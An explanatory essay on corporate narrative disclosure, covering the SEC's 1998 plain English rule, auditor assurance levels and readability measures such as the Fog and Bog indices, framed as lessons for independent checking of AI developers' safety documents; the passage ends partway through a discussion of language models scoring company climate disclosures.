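# Plain-Language Rules and Outside Assurance for Company Narratives, and What They Suggest for AI Safety Documents

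## Company narratives and the two ways of policing them

Companies that sell shares to the public must regularly publish reports about themselves. These reports include financial statements, which an independent accountant audits. Most of the rest is prose written by management: a description of the business, a list of risks, an explanation of why profits rose or fell, a letter to shareholders. This prose is called narrative disclosure. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, sets the topics that companies must cover. Since October 1998, its plain English rule has also governed how they write the front part of one important document. Auditors have a limited duty to read the text that accompanies the financial statements. Some companies also pay an independent practitioner to check their reports on environmental and social matters.

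Company annual reports contain more prose than numbers. *Discretionary Disclosure Strategies in Corporate Narratives* (Merkl-Davies and Brennan, 2007), a review of the accounting research, cites a survey of 100 listed UK companies in which narrative filled 57 percent of the annual report in 2000, up from 45 percent in 1996. The paper *Strategic complexity in disclosure* gives a figure of roughly 80 percent, though the two estimates may not count the same things.

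### What a prospectus and an annual report contain

A prospectus is the document that offers securities to investors. Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, and the prospectus makes up most of that filing. Such a company typically has no history of public reporting, so investors often have no other source of information. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* lists the main sections. A summary comes first, followed by the risk factors, which management thinks could significantly hurt the business or the investment. Shorter sections cover how the company will use the money, whether it expects to pay dividends, and how much more new investors are paying per share than the founders did. A longer section describes the products, markets and competitors. In "management's discussion and analysis"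 (MD&A), executives explain in narrative form why the results changed and what might change them again.

The prospectus also contains the financial statements and their notes, with the auditor's opinion directly in front of them. Smaller companies and "emerging growth companies", generally those with revenue below $1.235 billion, must include two years of audited statements, and any other company going public must include three. The auditor's opinion covers these statements but not the narrative sections.

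Once its shares trade, the company files an annual report with the SEC on Form 10-K. SEC rules fix the order of topics, so a reader who knows one 10-K can find their way around any other. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, Item 1 describes the business and Item 1A sets out the risk factors. Companies generally list these in order of importance, and in practice they say little about how they are addressing them. Item 7 is the MD&A, where management tells the company's story in its own words and explains the estimates behind the accounts. Item 8 contains the audited financial statements. The notes to the statements are also prose, but they are part of what is audited, so they do not count as narrative disclosure. At large companies, the auditor also reports on the internal controls over financial reporting.

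Shareholders also receive an annual report before the meetings at which they elect directors. Some companies send the 10-K. Others print a glossy publication, which often opens with a letter from the chairman or chief executive, where management can write most freely. Many companies also publish a sustainability report on matters such as emissions, energy use and working conditions, either within the annual report or separately. Much of its data comes from outside the accounting system, and the auditor's opinion on the financial statements does not cover it.

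The SEC only partly checks these narratives. It reviews every public company's financial statements at least once every three years, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires, and its staff may write to a company whose disclosure appears to break the rules or to lack explanation or clarity. Its comments on a first prospectus often lead to revisions. But the SEC warns investors that its review does not guarantee that the disclosure is complete or accurate. The company and the others who prepare the document remain responsible for that. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the 10-K, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they are company insiders.

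### Why obscurity can pay, and how true sentences mislead

Managers can gain when readers find bad news late or not at all. Their pay often depends on the share price, for example through stock options, and a poor result pushes that price down. Making the result hard to find is less risky than lying about it, which is illegal. Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, explains the mechanism with the accounting scholar Bloomfield's hypothesis that the more effort information takes to process, the less completely, or the later, the share price reflects it. A manager who makes a bad year harder to understand may therefore soften or delay the fall in the share price. The investor Warren Buffett voiced the same suspicion in 1998, in a remark quoted at the start of *Strategic complexity in disclosure*. He thought some issuers would rather readers did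 not understand a subject the law obliges them to raise.

Some economists disagree, arguing that if investors can recognise evasive writing, they will mark the shares down, the company will pay more for its capital, and managers will do better by being clear. Merkl-Davies and Brennan found that researchers tended to assume one view or the other, and that only eight studies had managed to test between them. Li adds that unclear prose about the year just ended hides little, because the 10-K already contains the numbers. Managers have more to gain from obscuring the future, in particular the fact that this year's good profit will not last.

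The evidence fits that last point best. Li (2008) scored 10-K filings from 1994 to 2004, covering 55,719 company-years, by length and by a readability formula based on features such as sentence length. Companies with lower earnings filed reports that were harder to read, but the difference was small. The stronger result was that among profitable companies, profits were less likely to last at those with harder-to-read reports. Earlier studies, most with samples of a hundred companies or fewer, had mixed results. In Merkl-Davies and Brennan's survey, one study of 60 Hong Kong companies linked difficult prose to bad news, while one of 64 British companies found no sign that poor performers wrote more obscurely.

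Difficult prose can also have an innocent cause. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, point out that it may convey complex information, such as a useful technical explanation, and they developed a method to separate this informative complexity from evasive complexity in companies' quarterly earnings calls. Huang and Bushee (2019), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, found that the evasive component was associated with weaker earnings growth afterwards and the informative component with stronger growth. So the incentive to obscure seems to have a detectable effect across many companies, but nobody can infer from one difficult document that its writers had something to hide.

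An easy-to-read text can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a company's profit has fallen by a third this year but is still above its level of five years ago. A chairman's letter that mentions only the five-year growth contains no false statement, but it will mislead a hurried reader. Merkl-Davies and Brennan sort such techniques into seven types. Two obscure bad news, through hard sentences or persuasive rhetoric. Four play up good news, through upbeat wording, prominent placement, a flattering comparison, or the choice of whichever earnings figure looks best. In the seventh, managers take credit for successes and blame outside events for failures.

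In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids misleading statements in connection with the sale of securities, covers half-truths but not pure omissions. SCOTUSblog quotes Justice Sotomayor's illustration of a child who has eaten a whole cake. If he keeps quiet, that is a pure omission, but if he tells his parents that he had dessert, it is a half-truth. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content close to 3 percent. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a cap of 0.5 percent on sulfur in ship fuel, to apply by 2020, which Macquarie did not discuss in its offering documents. In February 2018 the company announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its shares fell 41 percent. An investor sued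 under the rule. Under the Court's holding, the investor had to identify something the company did say that its silence made misleading.

After this ruling, the SEC can still prosecute a company that leaves out information SEC rules require. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 also creates liability for omitting required facts from a registration statement, so readers of a prospectus have firmer protection against omissions than readers of a 10-K.

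### Two controls and what each can catch

Regulators have two main tools against these failures. The first is a rule about the writing. The SEC's *Plain English Disclosure* (1998) introduced the plain English rule, which applies to the cover, summary and risk factors of a prospectus. According to the release, disclosure law does not protect investors if a prospectus fails to communicate clearly, and prospectuses at the time used language foreign to all but financial or legal experts. The second tool is to have an outsider read the content or test it against evidence. The two tools address different faults, as a simple grid shows.

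| | Accurate and complete | Inaccurate or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | No failure | Clear but misleading. A writing rule misses this; an outsider who tests the content can catch it. |
| Hard to read | True but buried. A writing rule can catch this; an outsider will do so only if clarity is among the things to check. | Both failures at once. A writing rule can catch the obscurity, and an outsider the error or gap. |

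A writing rule does not cover the top right corner, and the energy company Enron is an example. Its letter to shareholders for 2000, the last before its collapse, called the year "a success by any measure" and announced record net income of $1.3 billion. The language was already easy to follow, so shorter sentences would not have helped. Merkl-Davies and Brennan reproduce the letter as a case of managers using words to shape readers' perceptions when the underlying numbers did not match.

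In the bottom left corner, the outsider has the difficulty. An accountant who traces each figure in a dense report to its source may find nothing wrong, even though readers cannot use the report. Some regimes therefore count serious obscurity as a material misstatement, meaning an error, omission or obscurity large enough to affect what a reader decides. This gives the accountant grounds to object to the writing itself.

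Boilerplate, meaning standard wording that could appear in any company's document, does not fit neatly into the grid. A warning that competition may reduce profits, for example, is readable and true. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what the company knew and left out, which neither a style rule nor a check of the sentences on the page can reveal. To judge completeness, an outsider needs a list of what the document should contain. In securities law, the SEC supplies much of that list.

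### How far an outsider's check can go

Assurance is a conclusion by an independent practitioner, based on evidence, on whether information meets stated criteria. The company prepares the information and usually pays for the work. The practitioner, often an accounting firm, gathers evidence and compares the information with the criteria. The reader, who has no access to the company's records, relies on the practitioner's conclusion. A familiar example is the audit of financial statements, where US companies have detailed criteria in the accounting rules known as GAAP. Narrative disclosure often has no comparable criteria.

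The lightest check that an auditor makes on narrative disclosure falls short of assurance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards for US public companies, calls the material around the audited financial statements "other information". Under the PCAOB's *AS 2710*, the auditor should read this material in an annual report and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements, but does not have to corroborate it. A footnote adds that reading alone is an inadequate basis for an opinion. *AS 2710* does not apply to registration statements under the 1933 Act, including prospectuses offering new shares, for which auditors follow other standards.

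Above this step come two levels of assurance, which differ in how much work the practitioner does and how firmly the conclusion reads.

| Outside check | What the outsider does | What the reader can rely on | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The company's word and its legal liability | A sustainability report that the company publishes separately without assurance |
| Reading for consistency | Compares the prose with the audited statements | No opinion on the prose | Narrative parts of the 10-K and of the annual report to shareholders |
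| Limited assurance | Gathers some evidence | A statement that nothing found suggests a material misstatement | Sustainability reports, where the company buys it or a law demands it |
| Reasonable assurance | Gathers much more evidence | A positive opinion that the information meets the criteria | The audit of financial statements |

Readers may not notice where a given page falls on this scale. Annual reports print auditors' reports alongside management's prose, and researchers cited by Merkl-Davies and Brennan think this may make the prose seem credible even though no one has tested whether it is. The plain English rule is not on the scale, since it involves no outside opinion on whether the content is true.

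AI developers now publish their own narratives in AI safety documents, which describe their models' risks, tests and safeguards. The best known type is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model. Some laws have begun to require such documents, but the developer still writes them and has a commercial interest in making them reassuring. Readers therefore have the same two reasons for doubt as readers of a prospectus: the text may be too hard to follow, and perhaps nobody independent has checked it.

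## What the SEC's plain English rule requires and how it is enforced

The SEC asked companies for readable prospectuses for decades before it told them how to write one. Its 1997 proposal reviewed those earlier efforts. The Wheat Report, a 1969 study of the SEC's disclosure policies, found that prospectuses were often too long or complex for the average investor to readily understand. In 1982 the SEC added a requirement to its rules that prospectuses be clear, concise and understandable. In 1991 its chairman, Richard Breeden, told Congress that he would like to meet the person who could understand everything in some limited partnership filings. The SEC issued detailed advice on that type of offering that year, but its staff kept receiving unclear prospectuses.

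In 1995 a later chairman, Arthur Levitt, set up a task force, which recommended requiring plain English in parts of the prospectus. The SEC proposed a rule in January 1997, received 45 comment letters, and adopted the rule a year later. In the 1998 release, the SEC explained that it made plain English compulsory mainly because advice had not produced widespread improvement.

### Six principles for the front of the prospectus

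Rule 421(d) covers the front and back cover pages, the summary and the risk factors section of a prospectus. Companies must use plain English in the organization, language and design of these parts, and the language must at least "substantially" comply with six writing principles. The SEC illustrated each principle in its 1997 proposal, mostly with real or typical prospectus wording.

| Principle | Typical wording | The SEC's remedy |
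|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | Sentences of 60 to 100 words | Sentences of 25 to 30 words |
| Definite, concrete, everyday words | Losses include "certain significant, non-cash accounting charges" | Losses came partly from writing off goodwill (the premium paid over the value of a company's assets) from ten acquisitions |
| Active voice | "No person has been authorized to give any information" | "We have not authorized anyone" to do so |
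| Tables or bullet lists for complex material, whenever possible | One dense paragraph on what counts as a default on a debt | An "if-then" table: each type of default, and what the lenders can do about it |
| No legal jargon or highly technical business terms | New debt ranks "pari passu" with other senior debt | New debt ranks "equally" |
| No multiple negatives | "No clause can become valid unless approved by both parties" | "A clause becomes valid only if both parties approve it" |

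The SEC also limited the front cover to one page and stopped prescribing the type for the legal warnings there, because warnings set entirely in capital letters are harder to read. The cover must still direct readers to the page where the risk factors begin. A summary is optional, but any summary must be brief and in plain English.

The SEC also regulated the content of risk factors. An accompanying rule, Item 503 of Regulation S-K (the SEC's rulebook for the non-financial parts of filings), required companies to leave out risks that could apply to any issuer or any offering, and to explain how each risk affected them under a subheading that described it. The SEC gave the example of a company that is about to list its shares on a national exchange and warns that it cannot promise an active market for them. The warning is useless to investors unless the company has reason to doubt that a market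 will develop, in which case it should give the reason.

The rule applied only to prospectuses, so a company could go on writing its 10-K as before. The SEC's *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 7* (1998), published a month before the rule took effect, set out one exception. Some companies can fill part of a prospectus by referring to reports they have already filed. If a company did this for its risk factors, the risk factors in the earlier report had to be in plain English too.

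### The looser standard for everything else

The rest of the prospectus falls under Rule 421(b), the descendant of the 1982 requirement. The SEC amended it in 1998 to require companies to write the whole document in clear, concise sections, paragraphs and sentences, with short explanatory sentences and bullet lists where possible. Companies must also use descriptive headings, rely little on glossaries and defined terms, and avoid legal or highly technical business language where they can. In a note to the rule, the SEC warns against legalistic presentations, vague boilerplate, passages copied from contracts without explanation, and repetition that adds pages but no information.

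Rule 421(b), which covers the business description and the MD&A, is the weaker requirement. It does not require the active voice or ban multiple negatives. It is also harder to apply, because a reviewer can count the words in a sentence, but whether a section is "concise" is a matter of opinion.

To help with both rules, the SEC's investor education office published *A Plain English Handbook*, in draft with the proposal and in final form in 1998. The handbook offers techniques and has no legal force. Some of the SEC's advice in these years went further than the rule. For example, the SEC recommended "we" for the company and "you" for the investor, though the rule does not require personal pronouns. It also praised a 1996 Berkshire Hathaway prospectus whose cover carried a direct message to investors from Warren Buffett and his vice chairman.

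### Rewriting one risk factor

An invented example shows what the six principles do to a text. A pump manufacturer with yearly sales of $150 million includes this warning in its draft prospectus:

> Any of our principal customers can end its purchase arrangement by giving notice. If one stops buying from us, our results of operations could suffer materially. We could also breach the financial covenants in our credit facility, and the lenders could then demand early repayment of the outstanding balance.

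The sentence runs to 67 words. Splitting it where its clauses join gives three sentences, the longest of 28 words:

> None of the Company's principal customers is not entitled to terminate its purchase arrangements upon notice. Should any of them discontinue purchases thereunder, the Company's results of operations could be materially adversely affected. No assurance can be given that amounts outstanding under the Credit Facility would not then be accelerated as a consequence of non-compliance with the financial covenants contained therein.

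This version has shorter sentences but is hardly clearer. Removing the double negatives helps more. "None is not entitled" means that every one of these customers may leave, and "no assurance can be given that amounts would not be accelerated" means that they could be accelerated. The second and third sentences are still passive, which hides who would do the accelerating. In the active voice the writer has to name someone, as in "The lender could then accelerate the amounts outstanding," and the reader learns that a bank has power over the company.

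Next comes the jargon. To "accelerate" a loan is to demand immediate repayment, and "financial covenants" are promises about the company's finances in the loan agreement. With "we" in place of "the Company", the passage becomes:

> Our largest customers can end their contracts by giving notice. If one of them stops buying from us, our results could suffer. We could also break a promise in our loan agreement, and our bank could then demand immediate repayment.

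An editor who knew nothing about pumps could have done all of this. Concrete language is different, because the writer needs facts that the original left out:

> Losing either of our two largest customers could leave us unable to repay our bank.
>
> Three customers bought $96 million of the $150 million of pumps we sold last year. Each can end its contract on 60 days' notice. We owe our bank $40 million and hold $6 million in cash. The bank can demand the whole $40 million at once if our yearly sales fall below $120 million.

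Finally, a table shows which customers matter:

| If we lose | Our yearly sales would fall to | Could the bank demand repayment? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A ($48 million) | $102 million | Yes |
| Customer B ($33 million) | $117 million | Yes |
| Customer C ($15 million) | $135 million | No |

The finished version, with its table, is longer than the original. This is consistent with the rule, since SEC staff told companies that the goal was clarity and that plain English could lengthen some sections. The example also suggests that the rule's most important requirements are to use concrete words and avoid generic risks, because they lead the company to disclose the bank's $120 million threshold. Without those last two steps, the sentences would have been short, active and free of jargon, but thousands of other manufacturers could have printed them unchanged. A reviewer who does not know the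 loan agreement could not tell that the threshold was missing.

### What the SEC dropped, and what it refused

The SEC's 1997 proposal would have required companies to list risk factors in order of importance. The SEC also asked the public whether to cap the section at, for example, eight risk factors or two pages, and whether to limit the summary to three, four or five pages. It worried that plain English alone would not stop companies from listing many vague risks. After reading the comment letters, the SEC dropped the ranking requirement and adopted no caps, reasoning that disclosure should focus on communicating clearly.

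Many of the letters asking for exceptions concerned technical language. Technology companies argued that they needed specialist terms to distinguish their products from their rivals'. The SEC accepted that some terms are unavoidable but told companies to explain each one at first use and to avoid jargon that only competitors or industry specialists would understand. The SEC staff later printed two descriptions of Computational Systems, Inc.'s business. In its 10-K, the company said it sold "an integrated family of advanced predictive maintenance products and services". In a merger document written for the SEC's trial of plain English, it said it sold instruments that help companies work out when their machines need repair.

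Other letters pointed out that institutional investors want the exact terms of a loan agreement. The SEC replied that companies already file important contracts as exhibits, where those investors can read them. If a company cannot adequately summarize a clause in the prospectus, it should reproduce the clause and explain it.

Lawyers raised the more serious objection. The American Bar Association and the Securities Industry Association wanted plain English to be voluntary, because a company that simplified its text might leave out something material and be sued for it. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, the company's good faith would be no defense. Some letters asked for a safe harbor that would shield the plain English sections from liability. Groups representing public companies and mutual funds instead expected fewer lawsuits, because fewer investors would misunderstand what they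 read.

The SEC refused the safe harbor. It argued that plain English changes the wording of a disclosure without changing the information, and that courts should judge whether disclosure is complete by looking at the whole document, since no summary can contain everything. For the proposal, SEC staff had already reviewed case law and found few reported decisions imposing liability under Section 11, and none that depended on the use of legal language. This is decent evidence that legalese offers no special protection. The SEC also predicted that liability would fall, but it had less evidence for this. Companies that had tried plain English generally did not expect it to reduce liability, because they thought investors sue over the substance of disclosures, whatever the wording.

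### Comments and delay

The SEC enforces the rule by reviewing drafts. A company may not sell new securities to the public until its registration statement takes effect. Companies normally ask the SEC to put the statement into effect at a time that suits the sale, which is called acceleration. If the SEC's staff have comments, they send them in a letter before then, and the company responds with explanations or a revised text.

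The SEC staff who review a company's legal and accounting disclosures also review the language, and they put any comments on style in the same letter. Some commenters had doubted that correcting grammar was a good use of staff time, and complained that past staff comments had caused much of the repetition in prospectuses. The SEC answered that its staff would check whether a company had disclosed material information clearly, and would not correct grammar or object to an occasional long sentence or passive verb. The staff would object to design features and typefaces that made a page hard to read, and they asked for paper copies because the electronic filing system of the time did not preserve the layout.

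In the bulletin, the SEC staff said they might select some filings for a check on plain English alone, which they called a "monitor". The number of checks would depend on their workload. They also planned to train reviewers so that companies with similar drafts would get similar comments.

Rule 461 backs up the comments by letting the SEC refuse to accelerate a registration statement's effective date if the company has not made a "bona fide effort" to produce a prospectus that is reasonably concise, readable and in line with Rule 421(d). The rule tests effort, so a company that tries but writes badly should pass. When commenters predicted frequent delays, the SEC said the fear was unfounded and promised to work with companies on their financing schedules. Refusal is the only sanction for poor writing that the staff named in the bulletin, and they can only ask the Commission to impose it.

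The threat is still real, because a company that misses its planned offering date may have to sell its securities in a worse market. Under the "buried facts" doctrine, a court may also treat disclosure as false or misleading if the company has hidden material information, for example in footnotes or appendices, so that readers miss its significance.

Rule 461 works only while a company is waiting for permission to sell securities. A 10-K has no effective date for the SEC to delay. The largest companies can also use automatic shelf registration, which lets them register securities in advance and takes effect as soon as they file, so the SEC has no request to refuse. In 2026 the SEC proposed extending this option to virtually all exchange-listed companies, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). If it adopts that change, its power to delay will matter mainly for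 companies selling shares to the public for the first time.

### A cost estimate that rests on six companies

Before it made the rule, the SEC tested plain English in a pilot program with volunteer companies. The program began in 1996, and more than 75 companies had joined by early 1998. The SEC offered them advice and a faster review of their documents, so companies that already liked the idea or needed to move quickly were probably overrepresented.

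To estimate costs and benefits, the SEC questioned nine randomly chosen participants. Six replied, including one company making its first public offering. All six had spent more time than usual on drafting. Four estimated the increase at 10 percent, and the first-time issuer estimated 15 percent. The sixth company estimated 75 percent, but its lawyers estimated 200 percent.

From these answers and an informal survey by the American Society of Corporate Secretaries, the SEC concluded that legal and technical writing would take about 15 percent longer. Such writing takes up about 48 percent of the hours spent on a registration statement, so total hours would rise by about 7 percent. Averaged across all types of form, the increase was 60 hours per filing in the first year. At $120 an hour, that is $7,200 per filing, or about $54 million for the 7,531 filings that companies made in 1997. The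 SEC expected the extra cost to disappear the following year as companies gained practice.

As for savings, the SEC reported that plain English documents were 11 percent shorter on average, which would take 13 pages off a typical 116-page prospectus on Form S-1. Among the individual documents, one shrank by 35 percent, another by 15 percent, a third by 10 to 15 percent and a fourth by 5 percent. One did not change appreciably, and one grew by 1 percent. Without the company that cut 35 percent, which also took 75 percent longer, the average reduction falls to about 6 percent. The SEC then assumed that printing costs would drop by 5 percent, saving $3,160 per filing and about $24 million a year. By the SEC's figures, the rule would pay for itself in a little over two years if the drafting costs were temporary.

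PSA The Bond Market Trade Association, a trade body for bond dealers, disputed the estimate and warned that costs could rise by up to 50 percent. Costs would be low and temporary according to six of the nine comment letters that discussed costs and benefits, and more significant according to the other three. Twelve members of the corporate secretaries' society who had already written a plain English document predicted no material change. The SEC's own view had changed. In January 1997 it reported that pilot companies did not think plain English took them more time or money, but the six replies a year later contradicted this.

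The evidence for the benefits was weaker. The SEC expected investors to make fewer mistakes, spend less time reading and have more confidence, but it asked companies about this, not investors. The companies agreed that clearer disclosure helps, and two reported spending 12 and 20 percent less time answering investors' questions. The SEC also cited Citibank, which filed considerably fewer debt-collection lawsuits after rewriting its loan note in plain English. But a loan note is much simpler than a prospectus, and the borrower has signed it.

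### Extensions, and the proposals of 2025 and 2026

The SEC later extended its plain English requirements to other documents. In 2005 it extended the risk factor requirement to annual reports, and it applied plain English to executive pay disclosures in 2006 and to mutual funds' summary prospectuses in 2009. In August 2019 the SEC proposed revising its risk factor rule again, citing readability as one of its aims. Under the resulting 2020 change, a company whose risk factors exceed 15 pages must add a summary of no more than two pages.

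Paul Atkins, the SEC's current chairman, thinks the risk factor extensions have gone badly. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms* reports a February 2026 speech in which he recalled that in 2005 the commissioners had expected a concise discussion of perhaps two or three pages. Risk factors have instead become one of the longest sections of the annual report. He added that after 2020 many companies kept their long lists and put a summary on top, which made some filings longer. Atkins was arguing for reform, so his account is not neutral, but it is consistent with the SEC's 1998 decision to regulate sentence style without limiting length.

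Atkins blames litigation more than the SEC's own rules. In his view, companies list every risk they can think of so that no investor can later accuse them of leaving one out. Berman Tabacco's *SEC Chairman Highlights Shifting Priorities and Ongoing Changes at the SEC* describes his possible remedy, a safe harbor for companies that do not discuss the effects of publicized events likely to affect most businesses. Their silence would no longer count as a material omission under some or all of the anti-fraud rules. This safe harbor is meant to make companies write less. It is narrower than the protection lawyers requested in 1997, which was meant to cover companies when they simplified. Foley & Lardner, in *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), doubts how much it would protect companies against SEC enforcement and private claims. It might also add less than it seems to in a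 10-K, because the Supreme Court's Macquarie decision already rules out private suits under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure omissions.

The speech is part of a wider review of Regulation S-K, which the SEC's staff began in May 2025, starting with executive pay, according to Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026). On 13 January 2026 the SEC announced that it meant to reform the rest, so that companies would disclose material information without an "avalanche" of immaterial information. The review was still under way in late November 2026. The disclosure proposals that A&O Shearman lists from it and related projects cover executive pay, half-yearly reporting and the categories that decide how much a company must disclose, but not risk factors.

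The SEC's proposals go furthest on executive pay. On 13 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to replace the main pay tables with three new ones, cut the number of executives they usually cover from five or more to two, and limit the required topics in the accompanying discussion to three. Much as it did in 1998, the SEC wants disclosure that is "clearer, more concise, and less complex", but it now hopes to achieve this mainly by requiring less. An earlier proposal, from May 2026, would let about 81 percent of reporting companies give reduced disclosure on pay and other matters. Neither proposal has taken effect. According to the National Law Review's *Early "Black Friday" Gift to Reporting Companies* (2026), the public has 60 days to comment on the November proposal once the Federal Register publishes it, and the new pay rules will apply from 1 January 2028 if the SEC adopts them in 2027.

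## How readability is measured, and where the measures fail

SEC staff judge a prospectus by reading it, which takes time, and two reviewers can disagree about the same page. A readability score would be faster and more consistent. In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, Loughran and McDonald report that the SEC has considered using one such score, the Fog Index, to identify badly written filings. They think the formula suits business writing poorly.

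### The Fog Index

Robert Gunning developed the Fog Index in 1952. It combines sentence length with the share of long words:

Fog Index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The result stands for the years of formal education a person needs to understand the text on a first reading. A score of 16 therefore corresponds to a college degree, according to *NLP in Finance and Accounting (IV)* (2022), a blog post on these measures. Here is an invented warning in the old prospectus style:

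> In the event of the termination by a principal customer of its purchase arrangements, the Company's operating results could be materially adversely affected, and there can be no assurance that replacement customers could be identified on commercially acceptable terms.

A plainer version might read:

> If a large customer stops buying from us, our profits could fall sharply. We might not find others who would pay as much.

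| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 39 | 23 |
| Sentences | 1 | 2 |
| Average words per sentence | 39 | 11.5 |
| Words of three or more syllables | 15 (38.5%) | 1 (4.3%) |
| Fog Index | 31.0 | 6.3 |

The formula ranks the two versions correctly, but a writer can also lower the score without helping the reader. Splitting the original's first sentence after "affected" and dropping the "and" lowers its score from 31.0 to 23.4, a difference of more than seven years of schooling. Changing "customer", the only long word in the rewritten version, to "client" lowers that version's score from 6.3 to 4.6. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) cites earlier work by Tanprasert and Kauchak showing that writers can easily manipulate such formulas in this way.

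The word "customer" also illustrates the main complaint in Loughran and McDonald's 2014 *Journal of Finance* article. They found that common business words such as "company", "operations" and "management", which readers of 10-Ks easily understand, dominate the count of long words in those filings. They accept sentence length as a reasonable measure but consider it hard to apply to filings, where headings, tables, abbreviations and lists make it unclear where a sentence ends. A program that looks for full stops may treat a list of six ten-word items as one 60-word sentence, and so score a filing as harder to read because it uses the bullet points that the plain English rule recommends. In *A new measure of financial texts' readability*, Anand, Basu and Pathak had to discard "sentences" of fewer than ten characters, because a decimal point can look like a full stop.

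These faults affect the evidence on why companies write badly. Li's 2008 finding that companies with lower earnings file reports that are harder to read relied on the Fog Index and document length. Siano and Wysocki, in *Primacy of Numbers*, find that the prevalence of numbers in the MD&A largely explains the link between readability and profitability. Some of what looked like evasive prose may therefore have reflected how many numbers the text contained.

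### File size

Loughran and McDonald proposed a much cruder measure, the size of the 10-K's file in the SEC's online database. They defined readability as the effective communication of information that helps investors value the company, and they tested their measure with market data rather than with readers. If a 10-K tells investors what they need to know, the company's share price should be fairly stable after the filing, analysts' forecasts should be close together, and the company's earnings should be less surprising.

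Loughran and McDonald found that, after controlling for other variables, larger files went with more volatile share prices, bigger earnings surprises and more disagreement among analysts. Company complexity did not seem to explain the result, and file size outperformed the Fog Index. This is useful evidence about large groups of companies, but it does not show that any particular reader understood any particular 10-K.

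File size can mislead as a measure of readability because much of a 10-K file is not prose. Bonsall, Leone and colleagues (2017), in *A plain English measure of financial reporting readability*, warn that formatting code and embedded PDFs account for a large part of the variation in file size over time. According to research cited by Anand and colleagues, graphics and the tags that let computers read the figures also enlarge the file, but they make information easier to gather. Length can also reflect candor. According to *NLP in Finance and Accounting (IV)*, Leuz and Schrand found that companies lengthened their 10-Ks after the Enron scandal to be more transparent, and this lowered their cost of capital.

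A company with ten divisions also needs more pages than a company with one. Researchers can control for this with figures such as company size, but the problem is not limited to file size. The review *The Fog Index in Accounting Research Contributions and Challenges* points out that readability studies in general struggle to separate difficult language from a complicated business. A later survey, *Textual Analysis in Finance* (Loughran and McDonald, 2021), suggested that researchers measure complexity instead of readability.

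Loughran and McDonald asked the SEC to encourage concise writing rather than limit file size or pages, and they called a rule that simply dictated page limits unreasonable. They did not expect file size to work as a readability measure for other kinds of document, such as press releases.

### The Bog Index

Bonsall and colleagues agreed that the Fog Index misleads in financial reporting, but they wanted a measure of the writing itself. They used the Bog Index from StyleWriter, a commercial editing program. The index adds Sentence Bog and Word Bog and subtracts Pep, and a higher score means a harder text.

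Sentence Bog is the square of the average sentence length in words, divided by 35, the program's limit for a long sentence. Because the length is squared, doubling the average from 15 to 30 words raises the score from about 6 to about 26.

Word Bog adds up two kinds of penalty, multiplies the sum by 250 and divides it by the number of words. The first kind is for style faults listed in the SEC's *Plain English Handbook*, including passive verbs, legal terms, clichés, abstract words and hidden verbs ("make a payment" for "pay"). The second is for difficult words, based on StyleWriter's list of more than 200,000 words, which gives each word zero to four points depending on how familiar and precise it is. The Fog Index penalizes a long but familiar word such as "customer", while Word Bog may not.

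Pep is a credit for lively writing. Names, interesting words and variety in sentence length all earn it.

Bonsall and colleagues validated the Bog Index with a series of controlled experiments and with a regulatory change that affected the readability of prospectuses. The experiments are the more persuasive evidence, because an index that counts faults from the SEC's handbook will improve almost automatically when companies follow the handbook, whether or not investors understand more. The same doubt applies to compliance scores that other researchers have built from the SEC's own principles. Making the Bog Index a legal standard would also tie companies to one vendor's proprietary word list.

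Anand and colleagues instead measured "tone shift", which is how far qualifiers and multi-word phrases change the tone of a text. One 10-K reported that a profit margin "declined slightly". A method that scores words one at a time counts only "declined" and gives the sentence a tone of −0.0625. Allowing for "slightly" changes this to −0.0125, and the difference of 0.05 is the tone shift. In 10-Ks from 1994 to 2018, a higher tone shift was associated with more volatile share prices and lower earnings in the following two years. The measure also differed from others on how filings changed after 1998. But an honest writer may need the word "slightly", and a company could improve its score by deleting it.

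### Language models as judges and editors

A language model can take into account things that formulas ignore, such as whether a writer has explained a technical term. Cachola and colleagues compared both with people's ratings of reading ease for 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The Fog Index scored 0.21 and the more popular Flesch-Kincaid formula scored 0.16. The five language models they tested scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

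One summary was about "acute respiratory distress syndrome", which it explained as a very serious lung disease. Human readers gave it 4.05 out of 5, but most formulas rated it as college level or harder. The models matched human ratings better overall, but even a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about a third of the variation in those ratings. Summaries of scientific papers are also much shorter than a prospectus.

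Models are also doubtful substitutes for human readers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reports that three GPT models, answering mock exam questions for financial analysts, did no better on plainly written passages than on dense ones. If a model can answer questions about a filing, that is weak evidence that an investor could.

Companies can also use models to improve their scores. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the climate disclosures of European companies and checked the scores against the "A List" of leaders published by CDP, an organization that collects such disclosures. The model separated the leaders from the rest fairly well, both when it rated each response from 1 to 5 and when it compared responses in pairs.

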